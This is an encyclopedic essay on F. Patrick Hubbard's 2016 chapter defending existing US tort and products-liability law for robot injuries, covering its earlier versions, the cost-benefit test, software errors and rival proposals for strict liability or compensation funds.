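# F. Patrick Hubbard's "Allocating the Risk of Physical Injury from Sophisticated Robots" (2016)

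## The chapter, its earlier versions and the law it starts from

"Allocating the Risk of Physical Injury from 'Sophisticated Robots': Efficiency, Fairness, and Innovation" is a chapter by the American law professor F. Patrick Hubbard in *Robot Law*, a 2016 collection of essays. Hubbard argues that existing US liability law can deal fairly and efficiently with injuries that robots cause to people, without discouraging the people who develop robots. He expects the law to adapt as robots grow less predictable, but he argues against fundamental change, as Sousa e Silva reported in *Book review* (2016), a review of the whole volume.

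Hubbard held a chair in tort law at the University of South Carolina and co-wrote a treatise on that state's tort law, the branch of law under which injured people usually sue. He had earlier written about the American campaign to curb such suits and about whether an intelligent machine could qualify as a person.

Ryan Calo, A. Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr, law professors at Washington, Miami and Ottawa, edited the book. The publisher's page, Edward Elgar's *Robot Law*, lists Hubbard's chapter second in the book and first in a part headed "Responsibility". Kerr explained in *Media Advisory* (2016), the launch notice, that the editors had assembled the book because robots were about to create social challenges that law was "currently ill-equipped to address". Hubbard's chapter is a slightly odd opening for its part, because he thinks the law is equipped well enough to deal with physical injuries.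 In the next chapter, *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, Karnow (2013) instead judged the traditional theories probably insufficient to make companies liable for the autonomous robots they sell or use.

### From conference paper to chapter

Hubbard's argument was first presented publicly on 21 April 2012 at We Robot, a conference that Calo and Froomkin launched that year. Much of the book came out of the conference's first four meetings, according to the press review excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Robot Law, book review*. A second volume drew mostly on the same circle of contributors, according to University of Miami's *Professor A. Michael Froomkin edits second volume of Robot Law* (2025). The conference programme, University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012), lists Hubbard's paper as "Regulation of Liability For Risks of Physical Injury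 From 'Sophisticated Robots'" and the philosopher Samir Chopra as its discussant. At most sessions the discussant spoke first and the author then replied, according to University of Miami School of Law's *Video Archive of We Robot 2012*, so the audience probably heard Chopra's summary of the paper before hearing from Hubbard.

In *We Robot 2012*, a blog post written the same day, Chopra (2012) credited Hubbard with the claim that robots showing "emergent behavior" would change tort doctrine. Emergent behaviour is conduct that a robot has in effect learned and that its makers did not specifically predict. Chopra asked what would count as emergent. Living systems, the textbook case, keep themselves stable and can evolve, and he asked whether anyone would have to look for the same traits in a robot. He also asked whether the behaviour would have to come from the system as a whole, over and above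 what its parts do, and what the law should mean by autonomy, since some human beings would not have it on some philosophical definitions, such as Kant's.

Josh Blackman, a law professor, took notes at the session. He recorded a problem scenario in which emergent behaviour among robots acting in coordination causes an injury. His notes then list the difficulty of proving a defective design, tracing causation and dividing fault among several component suppliers; the possibility that injured people would ask legislatures to ease their burden of proof; federal standards that displace state injury claims; and licensing. Someone also asked whether robots themselves should be liable in tort. Blackman did not separate what Hubbard had written from what Chopra added, so his notes, though good evidence of what the session covered, are poor evidence of Hubbard's own views.

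Hubbard's *Sophisticated Robots* (2015), the second and by far the fullest version on record, filled some seventy pages of the Florida Law Review. The issue is dated September 2014, but the university's repository posted it in May 2015, so citations give either year. In his author's note, Hubbard calls the We Robot paper a preliminary version of the article. His stated aim is to establish whether the existing mix of liability and regulation is a "fair, efficient method" for balancing physical safety against the need to encourage innovation.

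Five of those pages describe the robots. Nearly forty then set out existing law: contract, tort, past lawsuits over robotic machines, and safety standards for motor vehicles, drones and general-purpose robots. About fifteen more apply liability law to future robots, starting with cars that still have a human driver and moving on to machines with no human in control. Only the last seven argue against rival proposals, both those that would compensate more victims and those that would shield manufacturers. Most of the article therefore explains how much existing law already covers.

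The chapter is shorter, at well under fifty pages, since it follows another chapter and Karnow's begins on page 51 of the book. No open copy of the text seems to exist, and the fullest published account of it is a single paragraph by Sousa e Silva. In that account, Hubbard uses law and economics to reach the same conclusion as in 2014. He expects the main problem to be evidence, because the proof a lawsuit needs is hard to gather when a robot learns and also interacts with other robots, other systems and living things. Designers could help by building robots that record the relevant data, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. He also expects makers to carry more of the liability as people play a smaller part in dangerous activities such as driving.

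The idea of holding the robot itself liable seems to have disappeared since 2012. Sousa e Silva observed that the liability discussions in *Robot Law* concern only human responsibility. The claim that emergent behaviour would change tort doctrine also seems smaller in the 2014 article, which has about three pages on "possible doctrinal expansions" for fully autonomous robots and whose overall conclusion is that the system can stay. But Chopra's paraphrase of the original claim is only one sentence long, so Hubbard may never have meant anything bigger.

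### What makes a robot "sophisticated"

Hubbard concedes that there is no generally accepted definition of a robot, and the 2014 article describes robots by five features instead: size, mobility, connectivity, autonomy and intelligence. Connectivity is the ability to receive and transmit information. Autonomy is the ability to respond to outside input by independently making physical movements. Intelligence covers how fast the machine can take in, evaluate, use and pass on information, and how far, if at all, it can learn from experience and adapt its later responses.

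Hubbard's definition of a robot is broad. It includes a Roomba vacuum cleaner, a car's cruise control, an aircraft's autopilot and perhaps a programmable thermostat, as well as, at the far end, HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He uses "sophisticated robot" for a machine that has much more autonomy, intelligence and connectivity than those of the early 2010s and is also big and mobile enough to injure or kill someone. He expected such robots to enter daily life "within the next decade or so", and his abstract gives the driverless car as an example.

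Hubbard draws no line at which a robot becomes sophisticated. He has little need for one, because on his account courts would apply the same basic rules to a thermostat and a driverless car without first deciding whether either is a robot. His definition of autonomy also avoids Chopra's worry about Kant, since it concerns only movement and doesn't require anything like a will. Learning is the feature that causes difficulty later, because a machine that learns can do things its makers did not predict.

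Hubbard thinks the potentially dangerous robots of his day were safe largely because their designers had limited what they could do. He loosely compares these limits to the three laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, under which a robot must not harm a human being, must obey human orders unless that would cause such harm, and must protect itself where the first two laws allow. Engineers do not program these laws into real machines, and Hubbard quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks saying that nobody knows how to build robots perceptive and smart enough to follow them. But a factory that fences off an industrial robot, or makes it stop when someone enters the danger zone, has a crude version of the first law. Keeping a "human in the loop", someone who supervises the machine or makes the critical decision, is a crude version of the first two combined. Hubbard's examples include autopilots,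 missile-firing decisions in drones, and Nevada's rules for driverless vehicles, which required a person on board with equipment to take immediate control.

These safety measures make robots less useful. People cannot work side by side with a powerful robot that sits behind a barrier or freezes when they approach, and a robot that needs an operator can assist that person but often cannot replace them. Hubbard asks whether society gives up too many benefits for this level of protection. He compares robots with cars, which injure and kill people, pollute, cause cities to sprawl and make countries dependent on foreign oil, yet hardly anyone seriously proposes giving them up. He expects society to treat robots similarly. As robots get better at identifying people and predicting their actions, designers will be able to shrink the danger zone and rely less on human supervisors, and society may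 come to accept more injuries for the sake of the benefits.

Hubbard puts no figure on either side of that trade. The comparison with cars also leaves out a distinction he draws a few pages later. Buyers can bargain with the seller over terms, and buyers and users both get some benefit to offset the risk, but a bystander may get only the risk. In a footnote, he rightly adds that people who neither own nor drive a car still benefit indirectly from motor vehicles. Whether a rise in injuries is acceptable depends a good deal on who ends up paying for them, which is a question for liability law.

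### Tort, fault and the burden of proof

Hubbard divides the American approach to safety into two parts. Legislatures and agencies set rules and punish people who break them, whether or not anybody gets hurt, while courts make wrongdoers pay after somebody has been hurt. A driver who goes twenty miles an hour over the limit and harms no one may be fined but owes nothing in tort. Liability still affects what people do beforehand, because a company that expects to pay for the injuries it wrongfully causes has a financial reason to prevent them.

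A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. Tort law is based on corrective justice, the principle that a wrongdoer must restore the victim to the position the victim would have been in without the wrong. It therefore does not compensate everyone who is injured. The person suing must prove that the defendant owed them a legal duty and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the harm is of a kind for which courts give a remedy. If any of these is not proved, the victim or the victim's private or public insurance bears the loss.

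Contract law follows the same pattern, except that the duties come mostly from the parties' agreement. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of commercial law that virtually every state has adopted, a merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. In injury cases, courts read that promise as requiring reasonable safety, which is basically the tort standard, so the difference between contract and tort matters less for physical injuries. Sellers can sometimes exclude the promise from the contract, but a seller who doesn't will almost certainly be liable for physical injuries that result from breaking it, probably to third parties as well as to the buyer.

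Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. A claim against the business that runs the robot would normally be for negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The court would ask what a reasonable person would have done or, in the economic version of the test, whether a feasible precaution would have cost less than the foreseeable injuries it would have prevented. Under either version, the court considers what the business could foresee and do at the time, so a better sensor that came on the market a year later does not count against it. Robots that learn are most difficult for the law on this question of foresight, and Karnow treats foreseeability as central to tort liability.

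A claim against the robot's maker would come under products liability, the law that makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defects in their products. The pedestrian would have to prove a defect in the robot's design, manufacture, warnings or instructions, not just that the robot hurt someone. Courts identify nearly all defects by a test much like the one for negligence, so the pedestrian usually has to identify a precaution that would have cost the maker less than the harm it would have avoided.

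Strict liability does not depend on the defendant having been careless. Hubbard finds only "pockets" of it in American products law, though people often associate it with that law in general. These pockets are where courts can protect what people reasonably expect of a product without being unduly unfair to those who sell it. The standard example is a manufacturing defect, where one unit leaves the factory different from its design and the seller is liable however careful the inspection was. Courts once made wider use of a test based on what consumers expect of a product, but only a dwindling number of states still use it as a basic test.

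### What Hubbard sets aside

Nearly all of this is state law and varies from state to state. The 2014 article relies on the Uniform Commercial Code and on the Restatements, which are summaries of legal doctrine by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and professors. Hubbard argues that overlooking the differences between states matters little, because a company deciding whether to develop a robot does not know in which state an accident will happen, and legal rules are never fully precise. He adds that doctrine varies less than injuries do. The same brake failure might bruise one person and leave another quadriplegic, with millions of dollars in care costs. Hubbard limits "innovators" to those who make, design, sell, lease or otherwise distribute robots and their physical components, which leaves out investors. He assumes that innovators compare the likely gains and costs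 rationally.

Two footnotes contain bigger exclusions. Hubbard does not cover the rules on damages, evidence and trial procedure. He also leaves out defences, particularly those based on the victim's own conduct, and most of the division of liability among makers and, to a lesser extent, between makers, buyers and users. He does touch on victims' conduct when discussing design and warnings, and on the sharing of liability where one company has agreed to cover another's losses. He says that the full subject is too complicated for an article of that length, and that the gap should not substantially affect his analysis because companies assess risk before any accident has happened.

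This is only partly convincing. What a company expects to pay depends on how often courts will reduce an award because the victim stepped in front of the machine, and on how much of the damages a sensor supplier would share. A company can estimate both at least roughly in advance, and both could change the amount considerably. For someone injured by a robot that several firms built, working out whom to sue may be a large part of the problem. Blackman's 2012 notes covered the division of fault among component suppliers, so Hubbard was presumably aware of the difficulty when he left most of it out.

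The chapter may or may not fill these gaps. Sousa e Silva's one-paragraph summary mentions neither victims' conduct nor the sharing of liability among makers, but a summary that short could easily omit a topic that Hubbard covered. The summary does describe gathering evidence as central to the chapter. This is close to one of the subjects Hubbard excluded in 2014, although collecting a robot's data is a separate problem from deciding what a court will accept as proof.

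## Hubbard's case for keeping existing liability law

Under the law that Hubbard defends, makers pay for a robot injury if a defect in the robot's design, manufacture, warnings or instructions caused it. Users, meaning those who own, control or maintain the robot, pay if their carelessness caused it. Victims bear the cost if neither happened or if they cannot prove that one did. Hubbard acknowledges that the rules put the cost of "efficient injuries" on innocent victims. He defends the rules mainly because they give makers and users a reason to prevent any injury that costs less to prevent than to suffer.

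### The cost-benefit test

Hubbard describes the economic test for negligence as a comparison between the cost of foreseeable injuries and the cost of feasible precautions that would prevent them. An actor who chooses to risk the injuries when the precautions would cost less is negligent. For a defective design, the victim has to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible, safer version whose extra cost is less than the cost of the foreseeable injuries it would prevent. The comparison covers the whole product line, so the cost of a part is multiplied by the number of units made and weighed against the cost of all the foreseeable injuries, each discounted by the chance that it will happen.

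In an invented example, a company plans to sell 100,000 delivery robots, and adding a sensor to each one would prevent 50 injuries in total, costing $500,000 apiece. AC is therefore $25 million, which puts the dividing line at a sensor cost of $250 per robot. If the sensor costs $200, SC is $20 million, so leaving it out is a design defect and the company owes compensation to the people the sensor would have protected. If the sensor costs $300, SC is $30 million, so leaving it out is not a defect and the 50 victims bear the $25 million themselves.

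Hubbard calls this efficient because the company has a reason to spend on safety until further spending would cost more than it saves. If the sensor costs $200, the company can spend $20 million to avoid $25 million in claims, so it fits the sensor. At $300, fitting it would cost $30 million and avoid only $25 million of harm. The company can make this calculation itself before anyone gets hurt, and no official has to decide which sensor a robot needs.

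Leaving out the sensor is efficient at $300, but that does not settle who should pay for the injuries. If the law made the company pay for every injury, the company would still leave the sensor out, because $25 million in compensation is cheaper than $30 million in sensors. The same 50 people would be hurt, but the company could add about $250 to the price of each robot, so the buyers would share a loss that otherwise falls on 50 people at half a million dollars each. Hubbard objects to the effect on innovation, because extra injury costs make robots more expensive to develop and sell, so companies may develop too few of them. This claim depends on how companies and buyers respond to higher costs, so the test alone cannot show that it is true.

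Besides the price of parts, Hubbard's safety costs include any loss in the product's usefulness and any new risks that the safer design creates. If the $200 sensor also made each robot stop so often that its owner lost $60 worth of deliveries, SC would rise to $26 million and the sensor would fail the test. His own example of a new risk is a car's rear fuel tank, which may reduce fires in side collisions but increase them in rear collisions.

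Courts rarely have precise figures, and Hubbard concedes that the terms "reasonably foreseen" and "reasonably feasible" are extremely and unavoidably vague. Written safety standards help somewhat. A product that violates a government standard for its design or warnings is generally defective for that reason alone. Meeting a government standard, an industry custom or a private body's standard counts in the maker's favour but doesn't decide the case, since a standard may be only a minimum. In practice, jurors give such a standard a lot of weight because neither side wrote it for the trial, whereas they assume that each side chose its experts to win. Hubbard advises makers who face uncertainty to push for private standards and to keep records of a detailed testing programme.

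Courts apply a similar comparison to warnings and instructions. A seller generally has to warn of a serious, foreseeable risk if a significant number of users will not know about it, so a paring knife needs no label saying that it is sharp. A victim cannot win just by proposing a better warning after the accident.

Makers also have to plan for foreseeable misuse. Some people will foreseeably drive drunk, so a car needs doors that stay shut in a crash, whether or not the driver was sober, if such doors are worth their cost. The same applies to obvious dangers that people will foreseeably overlook. If people would predictably put a hand where a robot could crush it, the maker could not defend the robot by arguing that they shouldn't have.

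### Where fairness overrides efficiency

Hubbard argues that the law imposes strict liability in limited areas partly because it is unfair to leave innocent people with the cost of injuries that were not worth preventing.

Strict liability applies mainly to manufacturing defects, such as a robot with three bolts where the blueprint specifies four. Hubbard gives several reasons why courts consider this fair. The defect affects only an occasional unit, not the whole product line. The defective unit fails to meet the manufacturer's own specification, which buyers and bystanders are entitled to expect it to meet. A shop that has to pay may be able to recover the money from the manufacturer, and companies can spread the cost of an injury more easily than victims can.

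Sellers can also be liable for someone else's mistake. If a manufacturer leaves out a shoulder harness that was worth its cost, the wholesaler and the retailer are both liable for selling a defective car, even though they did nothing wrong. This rule makes it more likely that the victim will find someone who can pay. It could matter a good deal with robots, since a young robotics company may be bankrupt by the time the case comes to court.

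The third pocket is innocent misrepresentation. If a seller states, honestly and after reasonable checks, that a robot always stops within one metre of a person, and it doesn't, the seller is liable for injuries the false statement causes. As with the missing bolt, the product failed to meet a standard the seller set.

It is hard to justify confining these pockets on grounds of fairness alone. The victim of a robot that lacks the $300 sensor is as innocent as the victim of the robot with three bolts, and in both cases the company is better able to spread the cost. The ability to spread costs therefore can't distinguish the two cases. The better explanation is that when a bolt is missing, the court can find a wrong by comparing the robot with the maker's own blueprint, without weighing costs. Hubbard sees tort as a way to correct wrongs, so he needs a standard of this kind before he will hold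 a seller liable. Whether a robot's software provides such a blueprint becomes important later.

### What users owe

Users normally have to take reasonable care in operating the robot, maintaining it, supervising its use and keeping other people away from it if it is foreseeably dangerous. Hubbard expects courts to ask what a reasonable person would do, because a jury can apply that test to an everyday activity more easily than a calculation of costs. The skill required depends on the activity. A bulldozer driver has to perform as well as a reasonably skilled operator. Similarly, the user of a driverless car would have to recognise when the driving system was malfunctioning and, to some extent, know how to respond. The user of a general-purpose robot might need skill in giving it orders and noticing when it had misunderstood one.

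Employers are a partial exception. In most states, workers injured on the job receive workers' compensation, which pays regardless of fault, and in exchange they cannot sue their employer in tort. They can still sue the company that made the robot.

Hubbard also considers whether a user has to provide a robot as good as a person. Some courts held landlords liable for replacing human security staff with a lock and buzzer because the new system was less effective. On Hubbard's narrow reading of these cases, courts would not require guards at all if guards cost more than the attacks they would prevent. If guards were worth their cost, a landlord could instead use robots that gave at least similar protection.

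Robot users could face strict liability under the rule on "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. The rule covers activities that are not in common use and that create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Hubbard says that one can do little more than guess how a judge would classify a sophisticated robot. A court might include an experimental driverless car but would probably exclude a mass-produced car with robotic features, as courts do ordinary cars. Any robot becomes less likely to qualify as it becomes more common, so the rule would affect early robots most. Hubbard accepts that uncertainty about the rule could discourage both makers and buyers.

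Chopra reported that the audience in 2012 discussed comparing robots with animals, children or other entities. In the 2014 article, Hubbard considers several such comparisons and finds that most of them support a standard of reasonable care. Parents generally have to supervise their children carefully but are not automatically liable for harm the children cause. Animal keepers are strictly liable mainly for wild animals, trespassing livestock and animals they know, or should know, to be unusually dangerous, and it is hard to say whether a future robot would resemble any of these. Employers are liable for employees' torts even when they chose and supervised the employees well, but Hubbard thinks this rule depends on what is special about human workers. He would hesitate to extend it to a robot without near-human self-awareness, and he adds that courts would also have to decide whether anyone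 could own a robot that had it.

### Robots that learn

Hubbard expects the basic structure of products liability to survive for cars that still have a human driver. The victim would still have to prove a defect. A court would compare the whole driving system with a whole alternative, which could be a human driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system causes 60 serious crashes a year where human drivers would cause 100. The system is defective if a rival design would have avoided the victim's crash and caused only 40 crashes overall at a reasonable extra cost, but not if the rival would have avoided that crash and caused 70 overall. So a maker cannot escape liability just by showing that its cars are safer than human drivers. Hubbard argues that if it could, liability would give it no incentive to make them safer still.

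Emergent behaviour is harder to fit into existing liability law, especially if cars also coordinate with other cars, the road and positioning systems. Hubbard writes that after a collision it may be hard to tell what went wrong, why, and what caused the injury, and that the problems of proof may be "virtually insurmountable".

Hubbard answers that current doctrine already covers such cases. The victim needs a reliable expert to testify that letting the car learn, or letting it learn in that particular way, failed the cost-benefit test and that this failure caused the injury. A victim who cannot produce that evidence loses, as such victims have for centuries. Hubbard expects victims to ask courts and legislatures to ease the burden of proof, but mostly without success, because the change would radically expand sellers' and designers' liability.

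Courts can apply a rule that victims lose when proof is too hard, but the rule weakens the argument that existing law is efficient. The maker ought to fit the $200 sensor, and does so because it expects to pay $25 million otherwise. If robots are so complicated that only half the victims can prove their case, the expected bill falls to $12.5 million and the maker saves money by leaving the sensor out. In this example, the incentive disappears once fewer than four victims in five can win, unless legal fees, bad publicity or a regulator make up the difference. The rule can therefore lead to injuries that were worth preventing by Hubbard's own test.

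How serious this is depends on how much proof courts demand and how much evidence robots leave behind. Hubbard notes that cars already carry event data recorders, and he expects a robotic car's "memory" to hold even more evidence useful to a court. In a footnote, he acknowledges that if nobody can identify the precise error, the issue may become whether the circumstantial evidence is good enough. Casey (2020) is more confident, arguing in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that faulty software has killed people before and that establishing fault did not require finding the faulty line of code.

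Hubbard thinks the liability rules are clear when several firms built the robot, even if the facts are hard to establish. Whoever sells the finished machine is generally liable for defects in its design or warnings. A component supplier is liable only if its part was defective, or if it played a substantial role in fitting the part into the design and that caused the defect. The victim will usually sue the seller of the finished robot, and pursue the suppliers only if that seller cannot pay or is beyond the court's reach. The victim may then have to find out whether a part was defective or the manufacturer combined sound parts badly.

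### Errors in code

Hubbard thinks courts are very unlikely to separate a car's software from the rest of the car. It is less clear whether they would treat a programming mistake as a manufacturing defect or a design defect. Software starts as a design, such as a flow chart or an algorithm, which programmers then implement in code. If they make a coding error, the code differs from the design, much as the robot with three bolts differs from its blueprint. The error would then be a manufacturing defect, and the maker would be strictly liable. If the mistake is in the design itself, the victim has to satisfy the cost-benefit test.

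Hubbard would treat a programming error as a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect. A software flow chart is much less specific than a blueprint that calls for four bolts of a certain size, so it gives a court no precise standard for judging the code. Bad code also affects every car that runs it, not just one car, as a bad bolt would. He cites Toyota's voluntary recall of 1.9 million vehicles over a programming error.

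The argument about flow charts works for vague designs but is weaker for exact ones. If a specification says that a robot must stop two metres from a person and a programmer types in two feet, a court has as clear a standard as it has with the bolts. The argument about scale works for any code, but it mainly shows that strict liability would be expensive, not why people hurt by an error in 1.9 million cars deserve less protection than a person hurt by an error in one. Hubbard cites an opposing article by Frances Zollers and colleagues, which favoured strict liability for software that causes physical injury.

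Hubbard may once have leaned towards strict liability here, but there is too little evidence to establish that he changed his mind. Blackman's notes on the 2012 session contrast fault in design, judged by costs and benefits, with "coded implementation (strict liability)", which looks like the opposite of the 2014 position. The line comes from notes on Chopra's presentation, though, and could be Chopra's wording or one of several options that the conference paper discussed.

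### Fixes, warnings and updates after the sale

A programming error may be easy to correct once it has been found. The victim's expert can then show the court a corrected program, which is an alternative design, and point out that the correction cost far less than the injuries. Hubbard grants that this is a good argument but doubts that it should be enough. He cites an estimate that a premium car in 2009 already contained close to 100 million lines of code. A fix available at trial may not have been reasonably available when the maker sold the car.

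Hubbard tentatively suggests that the victim should also need an expert to testify that a reasonable programmer could have eliminated the error before the sale. If a judge lets the case go to the jury without such evidence, Hubbard would allow the maker to present evidence of the state of the art, and the judge should tell jurors to decide by what was reasonably attainable at the time. In the test, SC is the cost of finding the error in time, which may be far higher than the cost of correcting it. An error that takes an hour to fix might have taken $30 million of extra testing to find. If it caused $25 million in injuries, the maker was right not to do the testing, and the victims would go uncompensated.

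Existing law also requires sellers to take reasonable care to warn customers of dangers they discover after the sale, if the burden of warning is smaller than the harm it would prevent. Reaching the owners of an ordinary product can be expensive, but a maker that can send a message straight to the car can warn them cheaply, so Hubbard expects courts to require warnings more often. He adds that the burden never gets close to zero, because warnings take up users' attention and people stop reading them when there are too many.

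Software updates could change the law more. Manufacturers currently have no duty to recall a product unless the government orders them to. Hubbard thinks there is less reason for this rule when manufacturers have a connection to their vehicles, and he suggests that courts might require them to take reasonable care to update the software, or at least to offer updates. He also thinks that sellers of robots that take special skills to use safely may have to provide training, or offer it with strong warnings.

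A duty to update would considerably soften Hubbard's treatment of programming errors. A person injured before anyone could reasonably have found the error would still lose, but a person injured six months after the maker found it, by a robot the maker could have corrected overnight, would have a claim for failure to update, even if the original program was not defective. Hubbard presents this duty only as a possible change, so under the rules he describes, the second victim would have to rely on the duty to warn.

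### From drivers to makers

As cars take over more of the driving, their own features, rather than drivers' mistakes, will cause a larger share of accidents. Hubbard expects the cost of liability to shift accordingly from owners and drivers to makers and other sellers. Makers would then charge more for cars.

Hubbard does not expect this to deter buyers, or to discourage makers much. Owners' liability insurance premiums should fall as cars become safer and the remaining liability moves to the makers. To use invented figures, an owner whose car costs $1,000 more over its life but who saves $1,000 in premiums has lost nothing. Hubbard cites an argument by Nidhi Kalra and colleagues that the shift might make manufacturers reluctant to introduce the technology. He replies that no such reluctance seemed to be developing, and points to the car companies then competing to build self-driving vehicles.

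Hubbard admits that some victims would do worse. Jurors can usually judge a person's driving without an expert, so a claim against a careless driver is fairly cheap to bring. A claim over a defective driving system needs experts and many hours of a lawyer's time. Because the lawyer normally gets paid only if the client wins, they will turn down cases where the likely damages are small. Someone with a broken wrist might recover money from a careless driver but get nothing from the maker of a defective robotic car, even if robotic cars reduce accidents overall.

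This also affects car buyers' total costs. If people with smaller injuries stop bringing claims, insurers no longer compensate them, and neither do manufacturers. Premiums can then fall by more than car prices rise, and part of what owners save is money that injured people used to receive.

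## The case for paying more victims and the case for shielding makers

Under existing law, many people injured by robots will recover nothing, while makers will be held responsible for accidents that used to be blamed on drivers. Legal scholars were already proposing remedies for both problems when Hubbard wrote the 2014 article, and he rejects them all in its last part. He argues that scholars on both sides assume existing law is failing without showing that it is, and that they either leave their schemes too vague to judge or give up on balancing safety against innovation.

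### Strict liability for driverless cars

In *Sue My Car Not Me* (2013), Jeffrey Gurney proposed making manufacturers strictly liable for accidents caused by fully driverless cars. As Hubbard reports the argument, assigning liability is complicated when nobody was driving, and the need for expert witnesses makes a lawsuit "too cost-prohibitive". The manufacturer can also spread the cost of injuries through the price of its cars.

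Hubbard concedes part of this, since he expects people with smaller injuries to drop claims they could have brought against a careless driver. But he points out that fault-based law has always left some victims without a claim worth bringing, and he wants evidence that driverless cars will make this much worse. He also asks what test would replace the weighing of costs and benefits, because American courts have already tried strict liability without a clear test.

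That attempt was section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1964. It made sellers strictly liable for injuries from any product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", but did not clearly define that condition. A ladder with a cracked rung is clearly defective. If the ladder is sound but lacks a $40 stabiliser, a court has to decide whether the seller should have added one, which is close to asking whether the seller was negligent. Commentators increasingly doubted the reasons for strict liability, and over the following decades most courts came to judge designs and warnings by weighing costs and benefits. The Institute later adopted that approach in a separate Restatement on products liability. Hubbard thinks Gurney's proposal would be "a giant step backward" to the problems of 402A.

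A rule for driverless cars could avoid the trouble with 402A by dropping the word "defect" and holding the maker liable whenever the car was driving itself when it hurt someone. Hubbard argues that this would severely hinder innovation, especially while human drivers still share the road and cause some of the crashes. Gurney would use comparative fault, which divides a loss according to each party's share of the blame, but Hubbard calls Gurney's references to it vague. This seems a smaller obstacle than Hubbard suggests when a human driver has run a red light, though blame is harder to divide between a slightly careless pedestrian and a maker that did nothing wrong.

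### Accidents that nobody can explain

*Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck, 2014) proposed strict liability for a much smaller group of accidents. Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, agrees with Hubbard that products liability can handle any failure that a court can trace to a person or company, and he thinks it can often handle failures with no known cause too. Toyota, for example, received more than 60,000 complaints of sudden acceleration, but engineers never identified a specific defect. An Oklahoma jury still inferred that the car was more likely at fault than the driver and awarded $3 million, and Toyota then moved to settle about 400 other injury claims.

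A defect is harder to prove when a failure is rare and fits no pattern. In Vladeck's example, a pedestrian darts in front of a driverless car programmed to avoid hitting people if at all possible. The car could swerve into a brick wall, which its occupants would probably survive, or brake hard. Instead it brakes gently and hits her. She cannot show a manufacturing defect, because every part worked. She would struggle to show a design defect, because she would need to prove that a better design existed, and jurors might even find what the car did sensible. A jury can infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, but it cannot draw that inference from a unique accident.

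Vladeck would have courts make the car's creators pay in these cases, whether or not anyone was at fault. He argues that it is unfair to leave the loss on a blameless victim, that the companies can absorb it or spread it through prices, and that money is better spent on injured people than on lawyers and experts. He thinks companies would innovate more readily under a predictable rule than if courts had to search for fault, with unpredictable results. Since the failure might lie in a sensor or in code from another supplier, he would hold all the firms that helped to create the car jointly liable. He also raises the possibility of making the car itself a legal person that must carry insurance.

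Hubbard does not mention Vladeck when he discusses rival proposals, but his question about which accidents count also applies to Vladeck's proposal. Someone has to establish that an accident is inexplicable, which may require the same experts whose fees Vladeck hopes to save. Vladeck's rule also seems to treat similar victims differently. A person hurt because a robot lacked a sensor that was not worth its cost would get nothing, while a person hurt for no known reason would get full compensation. Vladeck acknowledges that inexplicable accidents may never happen.

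A rule requiring makers to pay for unexplained accidents would give them a reason to record data and find the cause, an advantage Hubbard does not stress. Under existing law, a maker benefits when nobody can work out what happened, because the victim then usually loses. The rule would partly fix the weakness in Hubbard's argument, which is that incentives fail when victims cannot prove good claims.

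### Compensation funds and no-fault insurance

Kevin Funkhouser, in *Paving the Road Ahead* (2013), suggested copying the American scheme for childhood vaccines. Under a 1986 law, a tax on vaccine sales pays into a fund that compensates injured children regardless of fault. Families who find the offer too low can still sue, but most cases end without a lawsuit. In Hubbard's version of the proposal, car sellers would pay for the fund and in return be immune from tort claims.

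Hubbard asks whether such a fund would cover crashes caused by human error, poor maintenance or bad weather, or crashes in which the automated system played some part but was not defective. He also asks how much the fund would pay, whether it would cover pain and suffering or losses to the victim's family, and how it would fit with workers' compensation and social security. He concludes that proposals which leave these questions open "cannot be evaluated". The questions are fair, but legislators routinely settle questions like them when drafting a statute. Workers' compensation laws handle the same coverage problem tolerably well by covering injuries that arise out of and in the course of employment. A fund for cars could similarly cover injuries that arise out of automated driving.

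The comparison with workers' compensation later gained more support. A student journal article, *Addressing Manufacturers’ Liability in Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars*, credits Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin with proposing a fund on that model, but the article prefers to try products liability first. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* presents the case that workers' compensation promotes safety and compensates people better than tort did, and that nobody much wants to go back to tort.

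If society wants to spread the cost of accidents, Hubbard would rather use first-party no-fault insurance, in which the injured person's own insurer pays. Nobody has to define or prove a wrong, so the scheme is cheaper to administer than lawsuits against makers. He admits it would be hard to adopt. States regulate car insurance and would resist a national scheme, and victims' lawyers would fight it. Makers might oppose it too, because existing no-fault schemes still let victims sue them. It could also cost more than liability insurance, since it would cover every accidental injury.

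Vladeck deliberately avoided no-fault insurance because he thought it had not worked as its supporters expected. In the 1970s and 1980s, they had hoped that fewer lawsuits would lower premiums. Hubbard faults Funkhouser for not specifying benefits, types of injury or administration, but he doesn't specify them for the alternative he prefers either. He can at least point to existing state schemes as models.

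### Employees, children and animals

Samir Chopra, who discussed Hubbard's paper in 2012, had considered a different way to help victims in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), written with Laurence White: treating a robot as its user's employee, child or animal. In some cases, this would make users pay even if they had not been careless. Hubbard doubts that most of these comparisons would change much, and he warns that any extra liability for owners and users would reduce demand for robots.

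The comparison between robots and employees is stronger than Hubbard allows. Suppose a business replaces a human courier with a robot. If the courier had carelessly knocked someone down, the business would have had to pay. If the robot knocks someone down, the victim has to prove that the business was careless or that the robot was defective, although the business benefits from the deliveries just as before. Hubbard objects partly because human workers can act as responsible agents for a company. But he also justifies the employer's liability partly on the ground that the employer benefits from the work, and that applies to robots as well. A court could ask whether a human courier who moved as the robot did would have been negligent, which would give Hubbard the test of wrongdoing he wants.

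### Immunity for open robots

Calo, one of the editors of *Robot Law*, was more worried about how lawsuits would affect makers. In *Open Robotics*, Calo (2011) distinguished closed robots, which do one job with the maker's software, from open robots, which can run anyone's software and take new parts. He thought open robots would develop faster, much as personal computers did once anyone could write programs for them.

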